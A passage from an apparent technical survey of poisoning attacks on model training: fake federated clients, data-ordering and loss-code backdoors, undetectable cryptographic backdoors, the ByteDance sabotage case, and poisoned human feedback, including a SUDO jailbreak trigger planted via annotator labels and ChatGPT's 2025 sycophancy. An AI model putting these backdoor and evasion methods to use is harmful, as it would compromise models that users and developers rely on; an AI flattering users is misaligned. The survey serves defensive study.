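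A fake client has no genuine data, so it can't estimate what honest clients will send, as Fang and colleagues' attack requires. It sees only the global model that the server sends out. In MPAF, the attacker chooses a useless model w′, for instance one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

λ(w′ − w),

where w is the current global model and λ is a large number. All the fake clients therefore pull the global model towards the useless one.

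Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients. With plain averaging, ten fake clients reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing on all three datasets. When the server used the trimmed mean on the Purchase dataset, 100 fake clients lowered accuracy by 32 points and 250 lowered it by 49. Two simpler attacks, one of which sent random noise, lowered it by at most 4 points with 100 fake clients.

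The server could not stop MPAF by limiting the length of updates. On Fashion-MNIST, a model trained with the trimmed mean reached 85% accuracy without an attack, but only 68% under attack with the best limit the researchers found, because a tighter limit also restricted honest clients' updates.

Sampling made little difference either, whether the server used 1% of the clients in each round or all of them. A random sample contains, on average, the same share of fake clients as the whole population. Sampling helps only when attackers are so rare that most samples miss them.

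Cao and Gong also objected to the sceptics' reasoning about compromised phones, arguing that security depends on the worst case and that the server might pick a compromised phone near the end of training. Saving earlier models is a reasonable answer to that objection, but it protects much less against fake clients that take part from the start.

MPAF is harder to carry out against larger deployments. Adding fake clients equal to 10% of Gboard's installations would mean emulating 100 million phones. At the $0.03 to $0.50 per account that Cao and colleagues cited for surveys, the accounts alone would cost $3 million to $50 million. For an app with 100,000 users, accounts for the same proportion of fake clients would cost $300 to $5,000.

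Houmansadr later helped to reconcile the two positions. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) accept that Gboard and Siri can keep out large numbers of fake clients, so an attacker must compromise real devices. Federated apps built on third-party software may lack that protection, and if a model is trained on a social network's users, many of them could be fake accounts. Internet-connected cameras and routers fall in between, because attackers can buy access to ones that criminals have already hijacked.

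The paper also describes a hybrid attacker, who compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to many fake clients. This removes the main limitation of fake clients, because they can now use attacks that require realistic data.

### Why attacks cancel themselves out

A robust aggregation rule often still lets the attacker push the model slightly in each round, so the final damage depends on whether the pushes add up. Suppose the attacker can move one parameter by 0.01 per round for 10,000 rounds. If we ignore the honest clients' updates, which pull it back, pushing in the same direction every round moves the parameter by 100. If the direction is random each round, the pushes mostly cancel and the parameter typically ends up about 1 away from where it started.

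Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that this cancellation weakened MPAF and Fang and colleagues' attack, both of which Gong had worked on. Fang and colleagues' attack always opposes the direction of honest training, which is fairly steady early on. As the model converges, honest changes become small and often reverse direction, so the attack reverses too.

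Xie and colleagues measured how consistent the crafted updates were between rounds on MNIST, with the server using trimmed-mean aggregation. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, about 10% of the parameters in the updates changed direction from one round to the next, and the model's error rate was high. In roughly the last 1,500 rounds, more than 40% changed direction each time, and the model recovered. With MPAF, more than 35% changed direction throughout training. MPAF pushes toward a fixed model, but its push on a parameter reverses whenever the parameter passes that model's value.

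The PoisonedFL attack avoids the problem by choosing a random direction for each parameter at the start and keeping it throughout training. Moving a trained network far enough in a random direction ruins it, so the attacker doesn't need to know what honest clients are sending.

The fake clients adjust only the size of their updates. They estimate how much honest clients are changing each parameter by comparing successive global models, and scale their own changes in the same proportions. They also check whether the global model has been drifting in the chosen direction. If it hasn't, the server is probably filtering out their updates, so they send smaller ones.

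### PoisonedFL against eight defences

Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, with 10% taking part in each round. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Purchase, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. Besides plain averaging, they tested eight defences, four of which need some explanation:

- With FLTrust, the server trains on a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates agree with its own.
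- FLAME groups clients by the direction of their models and removes suspicious groups.
- FLCert trains separate models on different groups of clients and takes a majority vote.
- FLDetector removes clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round.

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 90%. The researchers assumed that an attacker using Fang and colleagues' method could see every honest update, while MPAF and PoisonedFL used only the global models.

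| Server's rule | No attack | Fang and colleagues' attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 34% | 72% | 90% | 90% |
| Multi-Krum | 35% | 44% | 35% | 90% |
| Median | 34% | 52% | 61% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 35% | 50% | 68% | 90% |
| Norm-bounding | 35% | 58% | 90% | 90% |
| FLTrust | 35% | 33% | 34% | 89% |
| FLAME | 38% | 38% | 37% | 80% |
| FLCert | 38% | 38% | 62% | 90% |
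| FLDetector | 34% | 34% | 34% | 90% |

Norm-bounding, the lightweight defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues favoured, failed completely against both fake-client attacks in these tests. Across all five datasets, PoisonedFL made the model no better than random guessing in 29 of 45 cases. PoisonedFL was weakest against FLAME on Purchase, where it raised the error rate from 12% to 28%. Fang and colleagues' attack did more damage than PoisonedFL against the trimmed mean on Purchase, with an error rate of 70% compared with PoisonedFL's 54%.

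FLDetector failed because PoisonedFL's updates are so consistent that it classified every fake client as honest. Xie and colleagues then designed a detector that flags clients whose updates change direction too rarely. It worked until the fake clients reversed about 8% of their parameters at random, which let them escape detection and still damage the model. Another detector, which flags updates that are too similar, failed once the fake clients added enough noise. Limiting the total distance the model moved during training helped somewhat, but the error rate remained high.

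These results refute the claim that standard robust rules are enough where fake clients can join in large numbers, but they are weak evidence about systems that keep fake clients out. On CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL broke most of the defences only when fake clients equalled about 5% of the genuine ones, which is hundreds of times the 0.01% that the sceptics consider realistic. Multi-Krum and FLAME still held at that level. Xie and colleagues also measured the final model, while the sceptics measured the best one. A company would notice a 90% error rate and abandon the model, so the attack would stop the service from improving but would not necessarily put a broken model on users' phones.

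### Both kinds of poisoning in one benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested data poisoning and crafted updates on the same datasets and against the same 17 defences. They simulated a few dozen clients, all of which took part in every round. Their benchmark did not include MPAF or PoisonedFL.

Averaged across the defences, seven of the eight attacks that used crafted updates lowered accuracy on MNIST from 95% to between 56% and 67%. On CIFAR-10, random noise, which a fake client with no data could send, was as damaging as Fang and colleagues' attack. Both lowered accuracy from 71% to about 50%. But these averages include defences that work poorly against noise, and Cao and Gong found that noise had little effect on the median or trimmed mean.

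The attacks that used poisoned data mostly aimed to plant backdoors. The simplest, a small patch with a false label, succeeded 73% of the time on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10, and barely affected the model's general accuracy. It also beat all five hybrid attacks, including model replacement, which succeeded 58% of the time on MNIST and 57% on CIFAR-10.

This seems to contradict Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who needed 50 times as many participants for data poisoning as for model replacement. Zhang and colleagues blame the hybrids' many settings, which an attacker has to tune for each dataset. Another likely reason is that malicious clients were far more common than 8 in 80,000, so they had less need to amplify their updates. So data poisoning is not always the weaker method, at least for an attacker who wants a backdoor and controls many clients.

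The benchmark can't establish which kind of poisoning is more dangerous overall, because Zhang and colleagues scored crafted updates by how much they reduced the model's accuracy and poisoned data by how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. They also found that crafted updates did more damage when clients reported after every training step, while most of the backdoor attacks worked better when clients trained for longer between reports. Training for longer between reports reduces communication, which matters for phones.

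No defence was best against every attack. FLTrust was the most effective against crafted updates, keeping average accuracy at 92% on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10. But backdoor attacks still succeeded against it 46% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 9% against Multi-Krum. The defences against crafted updates also did worse when clients had different kinds of data, as phone users do.

Predicting the next word is the best-known use of federated learning, but apart from Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction task, all these experiments used images or shopping records. The results may not carry over to federated fine-tuning, in which clients jointly adapt a working language model. A short fine-tuning run would give PoisonedFL's small changes less time to accumulate, and the company could return to the original model. Neither a short run nor the option to revert offers much protection against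 a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact.

### What decides the risk for a particular system

The cost of an account determines how many fake clients an attacker can afford only if the server accepts clients that aren't real devices. Device attestation, in which a phone provides evidence that it is genuine and its software is unmodified, can exclude emulators and make compromised phones harder to use. If attestation works, the sceptics are probably right to doubt attacks that use crafted updates, and the main remaining threat is false data fed to a genuine app. If a system has no attestation and few users, Cao and Gong's fake-client attacker is more realistic.

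The number of clients sampled per round matters most when attackers are rare and the server uses a plain average. If a tenth of the clients are fake, even a sample of 50 will almost always include at least one, so a small sample offers little protection.

Most of these defences also require the server to examine individual updates. Secure aggregation hides those updates, which rules out the ordinary versions of Multi-Krum, the median, FLTrust and detectors that follow each client over time. Even norm-bounding requires somebody to measure each update. The app could scale down its own update before encrypting it, but an attacker who controls the client would skip that step.

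## Tampering with a central training run while the data stay intact

Even without clients who can send it crafted updates, an organisation that trains a model on its own machines depends on the storage system that delivers the examples, the code that picks each batch, the function that computes the loss, the source of random numbers, and everyone with an account on the cluster. Somebody who controls any of these can corrupt the model without changing the examples, so a developer who inspects the dataset afterwards will find nothing wrong with it.

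### Why the order of examples matters

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small batch of examples and works through the whole dataset once per epoch. If the batches are random, their gradients match the gradient of the full dataset on average, though a single batch can be far off. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) points out that developers rarely check that the batches are random.

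Changing the order of the training examples can change the trained model, even if the examples themselves are unaltered. For instance, a model that predicts y as w times x might train for one epoch on 100 genuine examples, using each exactly once. All have x = 1, half have y = 3 and half have y = 1, so the best w is 2. With a learning rate of 0.05, each example moves w a tenth of the way towards its own y. If w starts at 2 and the order is random, it usually ends the epoch between 1.5 and 2.5. If all the 3s come first, w climbs to almost 3 and then falls to 1.01. If all the 1s come first, it ends at 2.99.

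Shumailov and colleagues write the effect of one epoch as

θ_end ≈ θ_start − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼ gₖ,

where θ stands for the parameters, η is the learning rate, gₖ is the gradient of batch k at the start of the epoch, and Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of batch j's loss. The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with the batches that came before it, so it changes when the order does.

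With one example of each kind and w = 2, the gradients are −2 and +2, which cancel in the first sum. Both second derivatives are 2. If the 3 comes first, the last term is 0.05² × 2 × (−2) = −0.01 and w ends at 1.99. In the other order it ends at 2.01. The difference is tiny, but an attacker who sorts a whole epoch can make it accumulate.

### Stalling a model with its own data

The attacker in these experiments controls only the delivery of data. The malicious code could be in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the program that loads batches in advance. In the black-box version, the attacker cannot see the model and knows nothing about the data beforehand. During the first epoch, the attack code records the examples and trains its own small model, called a surrogate, on them. After that, it ranks examples by the surrogate's loss and delivers them in an order based on that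 ranking, such as lowest loss to highest.

The researchers tried reordering whole batches, which leaves each batch's contents unchanged, and reshuffling, which moves examples between batches. The table shows the range of each run's best test accuracy across four ways of sorting. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes, and AG News contains news articles.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
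|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches reordered | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Examples reshuffled | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

The reshuffling figures understate the damage, because each of those models did best in the first epoch, when the attacker was still only observing. The image classifiers performed close to random guessing for almost all the remaining epochs.

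The reordering figures probably overstate how much order matters. In those runs, the attack replayed the data recorded in the first epoch. When the researchers resampled the data every epoch and reordered only the new batches, accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. Much of the original drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from repetition. Reshuffling resampled data was still destructive, and one such attack left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 35%.

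A developer who watched only the training accuracy could miss the reordering attack. On CIFAR-10, training accuracy rose from 95.5% to over 99%, because the model was memorising its training examples while getting worse at new ones.

An attack lasting one epoch can also set a model back long afterward. The researchers manipulated the order of the training data only in the tenth epoch, then returned to random order. When they sorted the batches from low loss to high, the model was still 3 points behind at epoch 100. The most damaging version, in which each batch contained a single class, held the model back for more than 90 epochs.

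### Backdoors made from clean images

An attacker who can also choose which examples go into a batch, repeating some and leaving out others, can plant a backdoor. This works because training updates the parameters using the gradient averaged over the batch, and different batches can have almost the same gradient. If genuine examples have the same gradient as mislabelled ones, they change the parameters in the same way.

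Shumailov and colleagues computed the gradient of a batch of poisoned images, each with a trigger added and a false label. They then drew 300 random selections of genuine images and trained the model only on the one whose gradient was closest to that of the poisoned batch. They tested this on CIFAR-10 classifiers that had already trained normally for ten epochs, and most learned the trigger after three to five such batches.

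The backdoor worked 91% of the time for an attacker who could see the model and used batches of 32 images with a flag-like pattern as the trigger. Ordinary data poisoning, which puts the trigger in the training images, worked 99.7% of the time. An attacker who relied on a surrogate model succeeded 49% to 68% of the time, depending on batch size. A trigger made of nine white lines worked 34% of the time when the attacker could see the model and 18% when the attacker could not, where chance was about 10%. Results also varied widely between target classes. Both triggers altered 30% of the image, which makes them much cruder than the small patches that data poisoners use.

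Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind each batch came from. A developer can generate the data order from a recorded seed (the number that starts a random number generator), recompute it later, and compare it with a log of what the model received. The log has to identify the examples themselves, for instance by their hashes, because a compromised disk can return the wrong image when the right one is requested. The attacker must also be unable to choose the seed, because they could otherwise try thousands and keep the one that produces the most harmful order.

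### Malicious code in the loss function

Much of the code in a training run comes from open-source projects with dozens of contributors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, studied an attacker who alters only the code that computes the loss. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the code as it runs or the finished model. The attacker knows only the task, the general kind of data and the likely model designs.

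For each batch, the altered code computes the normal loss. It then makes copies of some of the inputs, adds the trigger, gives them the attacker's label and computes a second loss on those. It returns a weighted sum of the two:

loss = α₀ × (loss on the real task) + α₁ × (loss on the backdoor task).

The rest of the training software treats this number as the ordinary loss and lowers it as usual. The poisoned inputs exist only in memory during the step, so they never appear in the dataset.

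The weights are hard to choose. If α₁ is too small, the model won't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model will perform its main task badly. A blind attacker can't experiment with different weights because they don't run the training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had the code find the weights using an existing method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm. It picks the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient of the two losses as short as possible.

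Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (2, 0) for the real task and (0, 1) for the backdoor. The method assigns them weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a combined gradient of (0.4, 0.8). Its dot product with each task's gradient is 0.8, so a small step lowers both losses at the same rate.

In the experiments, the models kept nearly all their normal accuracy:

| Task | Trigger | Normal accuracy, without and with the attack | Backdoor accuracy |
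|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3%, 65.3% | 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | 69.1%, 68.9% | 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene | 69.1%, 68.7% | 99% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | 87.3%, 86.9% | 62% |
| Rating film reviews | A film director's name | 91.4%, 91.3% | 98% |

The object classifiers labelled any image with the trigger as a hen. The face counter secretly reported which of four chosen people was in the photograph. The review classifier rated any review that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive, so someone other than the attacker could set off the backdoor without knowing it existed.

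Defences against poisoned data did little to stop this attack. Gradient shaping, for example, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise, so that a few unusual examples can't influence the model much. This mitigated an attack that poisoned 1% of the training data, but the altered loss code still reached 99% backdoor accuracy because it added the backdoor to every batch, so the backdoored examples weren't unusual. The code could also evade two other types of defence, which look for triggers or odd behaviour in the finished model, by adding a third term to the loss that trained the model to pass the test. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also note that someone who trains a model on trusted data has no reason to run such defences.

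A careful reviewer could find the attack in the source code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the automated tests in three of the most popular PyTorch repositories checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. A better test would compute the loss for a fixed model and batch and compare it with a known value. This would catch a crude attack, but a test on an untrained model would miss code that activates only when the model has nearly converged.

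The extra computation also takes time and memory, but training speed depends so much on hardware and settings that few developers would know what was normal. Attacking only a tenth of the batches reduced this overhead considerably.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's defence checks the computational graph, the record of operations that leads from the inputs to the loss. Computing a backdoor loss requires an extra pass through the model, which changes the graph. An expert inspects a correct graph once and signs it. The training software then compares the graph at every step with the signed version, because an attack on only some steps can succeed. The method assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code. An attacker who could also alter the optimiser, which applies the gradient to the parameters, could corrupt the model without changing the graph.

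### Backdoors that no test can find

A company that pays someone else to train its model can't review the code the provider runs, so it can only examine the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases this examination can't reveal a backdoor. Their example is a bank that outsources a classifier for loan applications. The provider delivers an accurate model, then sells customers a service that changes a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the bank always approves the loan.

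The paper defines a backdoor by comparison with honest training. The honest algorithm, Train, returns a classifier that answers +1 or −1. The attacker's algorithm, Backdoor, returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. A second attacker algorithm, Activate, takes the key and any input x, and returns a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish Backdoor's classifiers from Train's with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

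This guarantee has two versions. Under black-box undetectability, the investigator can only send inputs to the classifier and see its outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger because it holds even when the investigator has every parameter.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve the first for any classifier by using digital signatures. The provider adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, even with the altered model's full description. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Seeing many triggered inputs doesn't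 help anyone make a new one. However, an investigator who reads the network's structure might notice the part that checks signatures.

The white-box result covers a narrower class of models, called random Fourier features. These have the form

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

The algorithm draws the vectors gᵢ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest provider draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution but otherwise follows the algorithm on the client's unaltered data. In that distribution, the product of each gᵢ with the secret key is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to an input therefore shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. The sum and the answer then change sign too.

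An investigator could detect this only by telling the crafted vectors from truly random ones. That would be as hard as finding unusually short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), which is infeasible under a standard assumption. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the difficulty of this problem. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a simple network with random ReLU units, based on a different hardness assumption.

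A trainer who uses clean data and the correct algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers, has an advantage that a data poisoner probably lacks. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted through poisoned data would be unlikely to meet the white-box definition of undetectability, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical patterns that existing methods can find.

The white-box backdoor is easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other and recover the key. The construction also covers only networks with one hidden layer whose random features stay fixed. Most neural networks start from random parameters and then adjust all of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box backdoor could survive that. The result rules out a general test that would certify any model as clean, but it doesn't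 prove that anyone can hide a perfect backdoor in a large language model.

Further training does not reliably remove a signature-based backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but has zero gradient for every loss, which means gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A client could instead add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, which disables any backdoor that depends on input changes much smaller than the noise. But a provider who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to need a larger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

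A better defence against the white-box attack is to have the client supply the random numbers, or to have several servers generate them together so that they are sound if at least one server is honest. Even a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the right algorithm on the right data would not reveal this attack if the proof did not also verify the random numbers.

### The ByteDance case

The best-known case of alleged sabotage inside a training cluster took place at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, after rumours spread on social media, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. According to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*, the company said its commercial operations, including its large language models, were unaffected. iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？*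 (2026) reports that ByteDance also rejected as seriously exaggerated a claim that the incident had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost over ten million dollars.

An internal notice from November 2024 said that in June and July the intern, unhappy with how the team shared its resources, had written and altered code to attack a research project's training runs. ByteDance then sued in a Beijing court. TechNode (2024) reported that the company sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

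The court ordered the intern to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected the company's 8-million-yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

Accounts of what happened still differ. In a podcast that month, the former intern admitted using a program written by GPT to freeze or stop a colleague's jobs about five times in ten days. He said the colleague had been taking other people's computing time, and he denied touching anyone else's experiments. If his account is accurate, he interrupted training but didn't corrupt a model.

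Former colleagues then published a very different version under their own names. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises their allegations, which no court has confirmed and to which he had not publicly responded when the article appeared. They say the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July 2024 and affected two projects, an image generator called LlamaGen and a larger video generator called Goku. They describe several changes to the software:

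- The code that divides examples among machines normally uses one fixed seed. The altered version used each machine's clock, so some examples came up many times, others never did, and nobody could repeat a run to find the fault.
- The optimiser sometimes added the gradient instead of subtracting it, which raises the loss.
- The function that limits the size of gradients secretly enlarged them but reported normal values to the monitoring system.
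- One machine would very occasionally skip a step in which all the machines exchange results, leaving the others waiting until the job crashed.

The estimated probability of a skipped exchange is between one in about 2 million and one in 262,144. Even at the lower probability, a job running on 300 processors that each made one such exchange a second would stop about every two hours on average.

They also allege that he tampered with the training data by adding noise to the stored text features that LlamaGen trained on, then rescaling them so that their overall size looked normal. That would be data poisoning by an insider, and it shows how someone with access to a shared cluster can attack both the data and the training process.

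The colleagues say their discovery was partly luck. On 30 July 2024, a team member examining a faulty machine noticed that somebody had altered its copy of PyTorch, the standard software library for training. Login records showed that only the machine's owners and the intern had used it. The next day, the team found what it took to be sabotage code in the intern's personal directory. Until then, they say, he had been attending the meetings where they discussed where to look next.

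In August 2026, ITHome's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reported that a court had sentenced an algorithm engineer to five years and ten months in prison for this kind of sabotage and ordered him to pay his company about 204,000 yuan. The report called it Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

### Safeguards for a training run

If the colleagues' account is right, reviewing the project's source code would not have been enough, because the altered files belonged to a library already installed on the machine. A signed build covers libraries too. The organisation assembles the code and all its libraries in one controlled place, signs the result, and lets machines start a job only if the signature matches. The signature shows only that the machine has the approved software, which could still include a malicious loss function that got past review.

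Signing also protects the files only as they were when the job started. To prevent later changes, the cluster can make the installed software read-only, and to detect them, it can compare the software's hashes with the approved ones during training. A separate machine should do the comparison, since an intruder who can rewrite PyTorch can probably rewrite a checking program on the same machine. Modification dates are poor evidence of whether a file has changed. The colleagues say the sabotage code restored the original dates after each change.

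Large training runs fail for many innocent reasons, and the Goku team spent months investigating hardware, networks and settings. To tell sabotage from accidental failure, engineers can use fixed random seeds and saved copies of the model to repeat a suspicious stretch on a clean machine and check whether they get the same parameters. Calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly from run to run, so engineers have to decide how much difference to tolerate, and an attack that changes the parameters by less than that could go undetected.

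Rerunning a few randomly chosen steps on a clean machine would catch a persistent change, such as a reversed optimiser, unless that machine loads the same altered library. Rare changes are harder to catch. If engineers recheck 1% of the steps, they have only a 1% chance of catching a change that affects a single step. They should also measure changes in the parameters directly instead of relying on the gradient size that the training code reports.

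Access limits reduce the number of people who can attempt such tampering. The intern could allegedly log in to another project's machines and write to storage that several projects shared. Separate accounts for each project would have blocked both routes, and login records kept on another system would have been harder to erase. These limits don't stop someone who has a legitimate reason to change the code. The main safeguard against that person is a rule that a second engineer must approve each change before the build is signed.

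## Human feedback and shared reinforcement learning

Signing the software and inspecting the dataset work best when data collection ends before learning begins, but in reinforcement learning, collection and learning overlap. The developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes one or more answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch of answers, so each new batch of training data depends on earlier learning.

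The cycle of collecting user feedback and updating a model can take only hours. The company behind the coding tool Cursor described training its agent on real users' reactions and producing a new version every five hours. For its code-completion model, Cursor had to release each version to users and gather their data before the next training step, a process that took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### Poisoned preferences

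Developers usually teach qualities such as harmlessness with preference data. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Because people can't judge every answer a model writes during training, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and its loss for one comparison is

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

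If the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1, the loss is 0.31. If an attacker swaps the labels, the loss becomes 1.31 and training pushes both scores the wrong way. The language model then learns from the reward model, often through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the scores of the language model's answers but penalises it for drifting too far from its starting point.

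Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a malicious annotator who could write prompts and choose between the model's answers, but could not write the answers. The annotator ended harmful requests with the word SUDO and always chose the more harmful answer. If the attack worked, anyone who added SUDO to a request could bypass the finished model's safety training.

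The researchers simulated this on about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model gave the safer answer the higher score, and whether the final chat model had a working backdoor.

| Comparisons poisoned | Reward model, no trigger | Reward model, with trigger | Backdoor in the final model |
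|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | No |
| 1% | 75% | 42% | No |
| 4% | 74% | 30% | No |
| 5% | 74% | 28% | Yes |
| 10% | 74% | 27% | Yes, stronger |

Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, was enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful answer most of the time when the trigger was present. Compromising the final model took ten times as many. Both model sizes became vulnerable at about the same percentage, and answers to prompts without the trigger stayed safe.

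### Why the reward model dampens the attack

The annotator has no direct control over the reinforcement learning step, in which the model writes the answers and the reward model scores them. The backdoor can spread only if a prompt contains the trigger, the model happens to write a harmful answer, and the reward model gives that answer a high score. If the model writes a harmful answer once in 100 tries, one pass through the prompts would produce about two such answers with 212 poisoned prompts, and about 21 with 5% of the data poisoned. The penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour also pulls the model back towards it.

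With 3% of the comparisons poisoned, the backdoor appeared if the model was trained on the prompts twice. It was still weaker than with 5% poisoned and a single pass, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. This may be because a more heavily poisoned reward model scores harmful answers higher by a wider margin. A backdoor that covered only requests about murder also needed just 3%. Rando and Tramèr suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback resists poisoning partly because it already has to handle honest disagreement among annotators.

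They also assumed the developer would reuse the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning. With new prompts, the model would probably never encounter the trigger during that step and so couldn't learn to respond to it.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes a similar attack on newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect by itself. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (about 90) in the earlier fine-tuning stage was also ineffective by itself, because clean reinforcement learning switched that backdoor off. But combining the two attacks worked on all but the smallest model. Rando and Tramèr had also included poisoned examples in the fine-tuning stage, which might explain their success, although they report that their attack works without this. Either way, a developer who tests each stage separately could wrongly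 conclude that both are safe.

DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In the same experiments, poisoning 2% of the comparisons was enough for DPO to produce a backdoor that worked every time. This supports the idea that the reward model step protects the language model. However, DPO can also weaken an attack. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an attack that poisoned 10% of the comparisons to teach models a hostile attitude to AI. It succeeded only 30% of the time in one model and 7% in another. This may be because DPO teaches a model to rank the poisoned answer above the clean one, which a model can do while rarely writing either.

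### Votes from ordinary users

If a developer also trains on votes from the public, an attacker can influence training without being hired as an annotator. A vote can only reinforce something the model has already written, so the attacker must first get the model to write it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, did this by asking the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads or a false one for tails. The attacker then votes for the false statement and against the true one. They reason that telling the model to write the false statement would work less well, because approving an output the model was certain to write changes the model little.

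The coin-flip prompt produced the false statement 43% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5, 47% with a Qwen model and 68% with Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A single user could therefore collect a few hundred useful answers fairly quickly.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr on simulated votes. They created 200 of the 2,000 training examples and took the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. One aim was to make the model treat a "wag", an animal they had invented, as real. On multiple-choice questions about invented things, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker ended each prompt with the question itself ("What is a Wag?"), and to 97% when the attacker could write the answers directly instead of getting the model to generate them. The model's general ability hardly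 changed.

The attack also worked on false financial news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. This resembles pretraining, where poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents, although 10,000 examples is far less feedback than a popular chatbot receives.

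Answers to open-ended questions were much harder to influence. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples, the model usually went back to its original answers about invented animals and financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, as 200 poisoned examples led the model to turn off a standard security check on web connections in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than overriding what it knows. The effects were also smaller with DPO, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

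These experiments didn't touch a live product, and a company might filter out prompts that tell the model what to say. But votes can change a deployed model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and trial users liked it, although some expert testers felt that it was slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

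The ChatGPT case shows that a company can miss a harmful change caused by feedback until after release. It was not an attack, and the votes came from a very large number of people, so it doesn't show that one user could cause such a change.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording how fast each account submits feedback and watching for sudden shifts, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings from one region. These checks would catch a crude campaign, but a hundred votes spread over several weeks and accounts would be much harder to notice.

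### Group-relative scoring and the answers that earn credit

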